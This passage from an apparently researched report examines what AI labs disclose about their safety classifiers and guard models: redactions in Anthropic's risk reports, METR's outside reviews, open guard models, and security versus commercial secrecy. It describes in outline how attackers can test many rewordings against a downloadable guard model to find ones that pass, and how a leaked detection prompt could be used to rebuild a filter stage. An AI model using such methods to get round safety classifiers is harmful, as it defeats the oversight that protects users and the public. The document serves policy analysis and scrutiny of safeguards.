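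Scaling that up to Anthropic's customers would be a mistake. Contractors may use the models far more heavily than the public does, and the report counted them because the safeguard was missing. The disclosure is more useful as a warning that an average catch rate measured on traffic passing through the classifier leaves out traffic that never reaches it.

### What the risk reports redact

Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, or for other reasons. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, but warns that many of these reasons will be "very high-level".

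Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on changes to the company's redaction rules and on the classifiers that restrict its staff's use of models. The Next Web reports that the public version withholds one incident in full. Readers therefore can't judge how serious the incident was or whether it involved a classifier.

Anthropic's other reports better explain why it withholds information. Anthropic says it left proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining out of its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Opus 4. The last reason is neither about security nor strictly commercial, and it is the weakest because a company can publish an unfinished analysis with a warning.

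In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding text. The text would increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". For the second reason, Anthropic itself weighs the public benefit against the harm to its own business. An internal team assigned to challenge the report did see the missing text. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic withheld a whole appendix, including its title, so readers cannot tell what it covered.

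*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, credits the August document with revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Including the contractor chats supports that view, since a company trying to hide embarrassing material would have left them out first. thezvi's praise is conditional on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst. The promise to mark each redaction covers text that someone wrote and then removed, but not facts that were never in the draft.

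### Who can see behind the redactions

Outside reviewers see more than the public does. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, received an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Its review of the August report was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led to only minor changes and didn't affect their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. They reviewed the part about misaligned models, not the part about chemical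 and biological weapons, which contains the contractor chats.

The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and its redactions prevent readers from assessing its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for one at other times. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done so for the August report.

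Even a full review would not make the missing cost figures public, because Anthropic bars reviewers from disclosing confidential information, such as "model architecture, cost, or size". Reviewers may still say whether the company was right to withhold a classifier's cost.

### Guard models that anyone can measure

Outsiders can learn the size and measure the speed of downloadable guard models. The smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 has about 1 billion parameters, and Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion. An engineer can calculate that putting a 4-billion-parameter guard in front of Gemma 3 27B adds about 15% to the arithmetic if both process the same text, then time the pair on a rented chip. If the result differs from the developer's claim, anyone else can repeat the test.

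The same access lets researchers find faults that a developer missed or did not want to publicize. The tests described earlier, in which thresholds chosen on one set of conversations failed on another, required scores for thousands of prompts. An outsider who sent the same prompts to Claude would see only whether each reply stopped, and might lose their account for sending them.

Attackers get this access too. Someone with a copy of Qwen3Guard can try a million rewordings of a forbidden request overnight, check each score and keep the ones that pass. Anthropic can watch for such attempts on its own service, close accounts and retrain its classifier. Its bug bounty results depend partly on its control of the service, because participants could not see the classifier's scores.

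Outsiders can also infer little about a company's service from a published model. A customer who knows that a guard model has 4 billion parameters still cannot tell where the service has set its threshold, how often it blocks chemists, or whether some traffic bypasses the guard model.

### Security and commerce are different reasons

Labs have the strongest security reason to withhold details that would help someone rehearse an attack, such as Google's detection prompt. The second stage of Google's cascade is Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions. Anyone can buy access to Flash, so an attacker with the exact prompt could rebuild that stage. Anthropic's detailed constitution and the disguises in its training data would also help an attacker rehearse, although its fine-tuned classifiers would be harder to reconstruct.

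Google has a weaker case for withholding which layer its probe reads. Customers cannot see Gemini's activations, so knowing the layer would be almost useless to them, though it might help a rival a little. Total traffic and the running cost of a classifier are also commercial matters, since knowing them would not help an attacker work out what to type.

Labs can still have legitimate commercial reasons for secrecy. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and a competitor that learned the model's size could skip some of the experiments. Customers who knew what the model cost to run could work out the lab's profit margin and press for a discount. Anthropic also notes that sharing some information could endanger its legal right to treat that information as confidential, though it expects this to be rare.

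These reasons apply much more to exact compute figures than to rounded ones. If a lab said that a probe and its second stage together take between 1% and 2% of the chip time used to serve Opus, the figure would combine the effects of architecture, software and traffic, and a rival could hardly separate them. OpenAI's figure of up to 16% of total compute and Anthropic's "roughly 1%" are both of this kind. The labs could publish more such figures, and define what they count, without revealing much to rivals.

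Secrecy about the rules makes blocks hard for customers to predict. A toxicologist, for example, cannot know which wording will trigger a classifier. Publishing the rules would also inform attackers, so this problem is hard to avoid, though vetted access reduces it. Publishing refusal rates for chemists, biologists and security workers would give attackers very little, and would let a research laboratory decide whether the product suits its work before paying for it.

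Regulators could in principle see both kinds of secret in confidence, as METR has seen some of Anthropic's, but they have no dependable way to insist on it. In a letter about security incidents at Anthropic, not about its classifiers, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions from members of Congress that the company had "failed to fully answer", including which models and dates a review of 141,006 test runs had covered. A letter doesn't compel a reply, and legislators who can't find out what a review covered are unlikely to find out how much computing a classifier probe uses.

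Independent researchers lose most from commercial secrecy, because their work depends on checking other people's numbers. They can study a classifier's accuracy on harmless questions without the attack prompts, but they need the true compute figures to tell whether a design meant to save compute did so on the model it guarded. Without those figures, the comparison between a probe and a retrained layer still rests on the illustrative values used by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.
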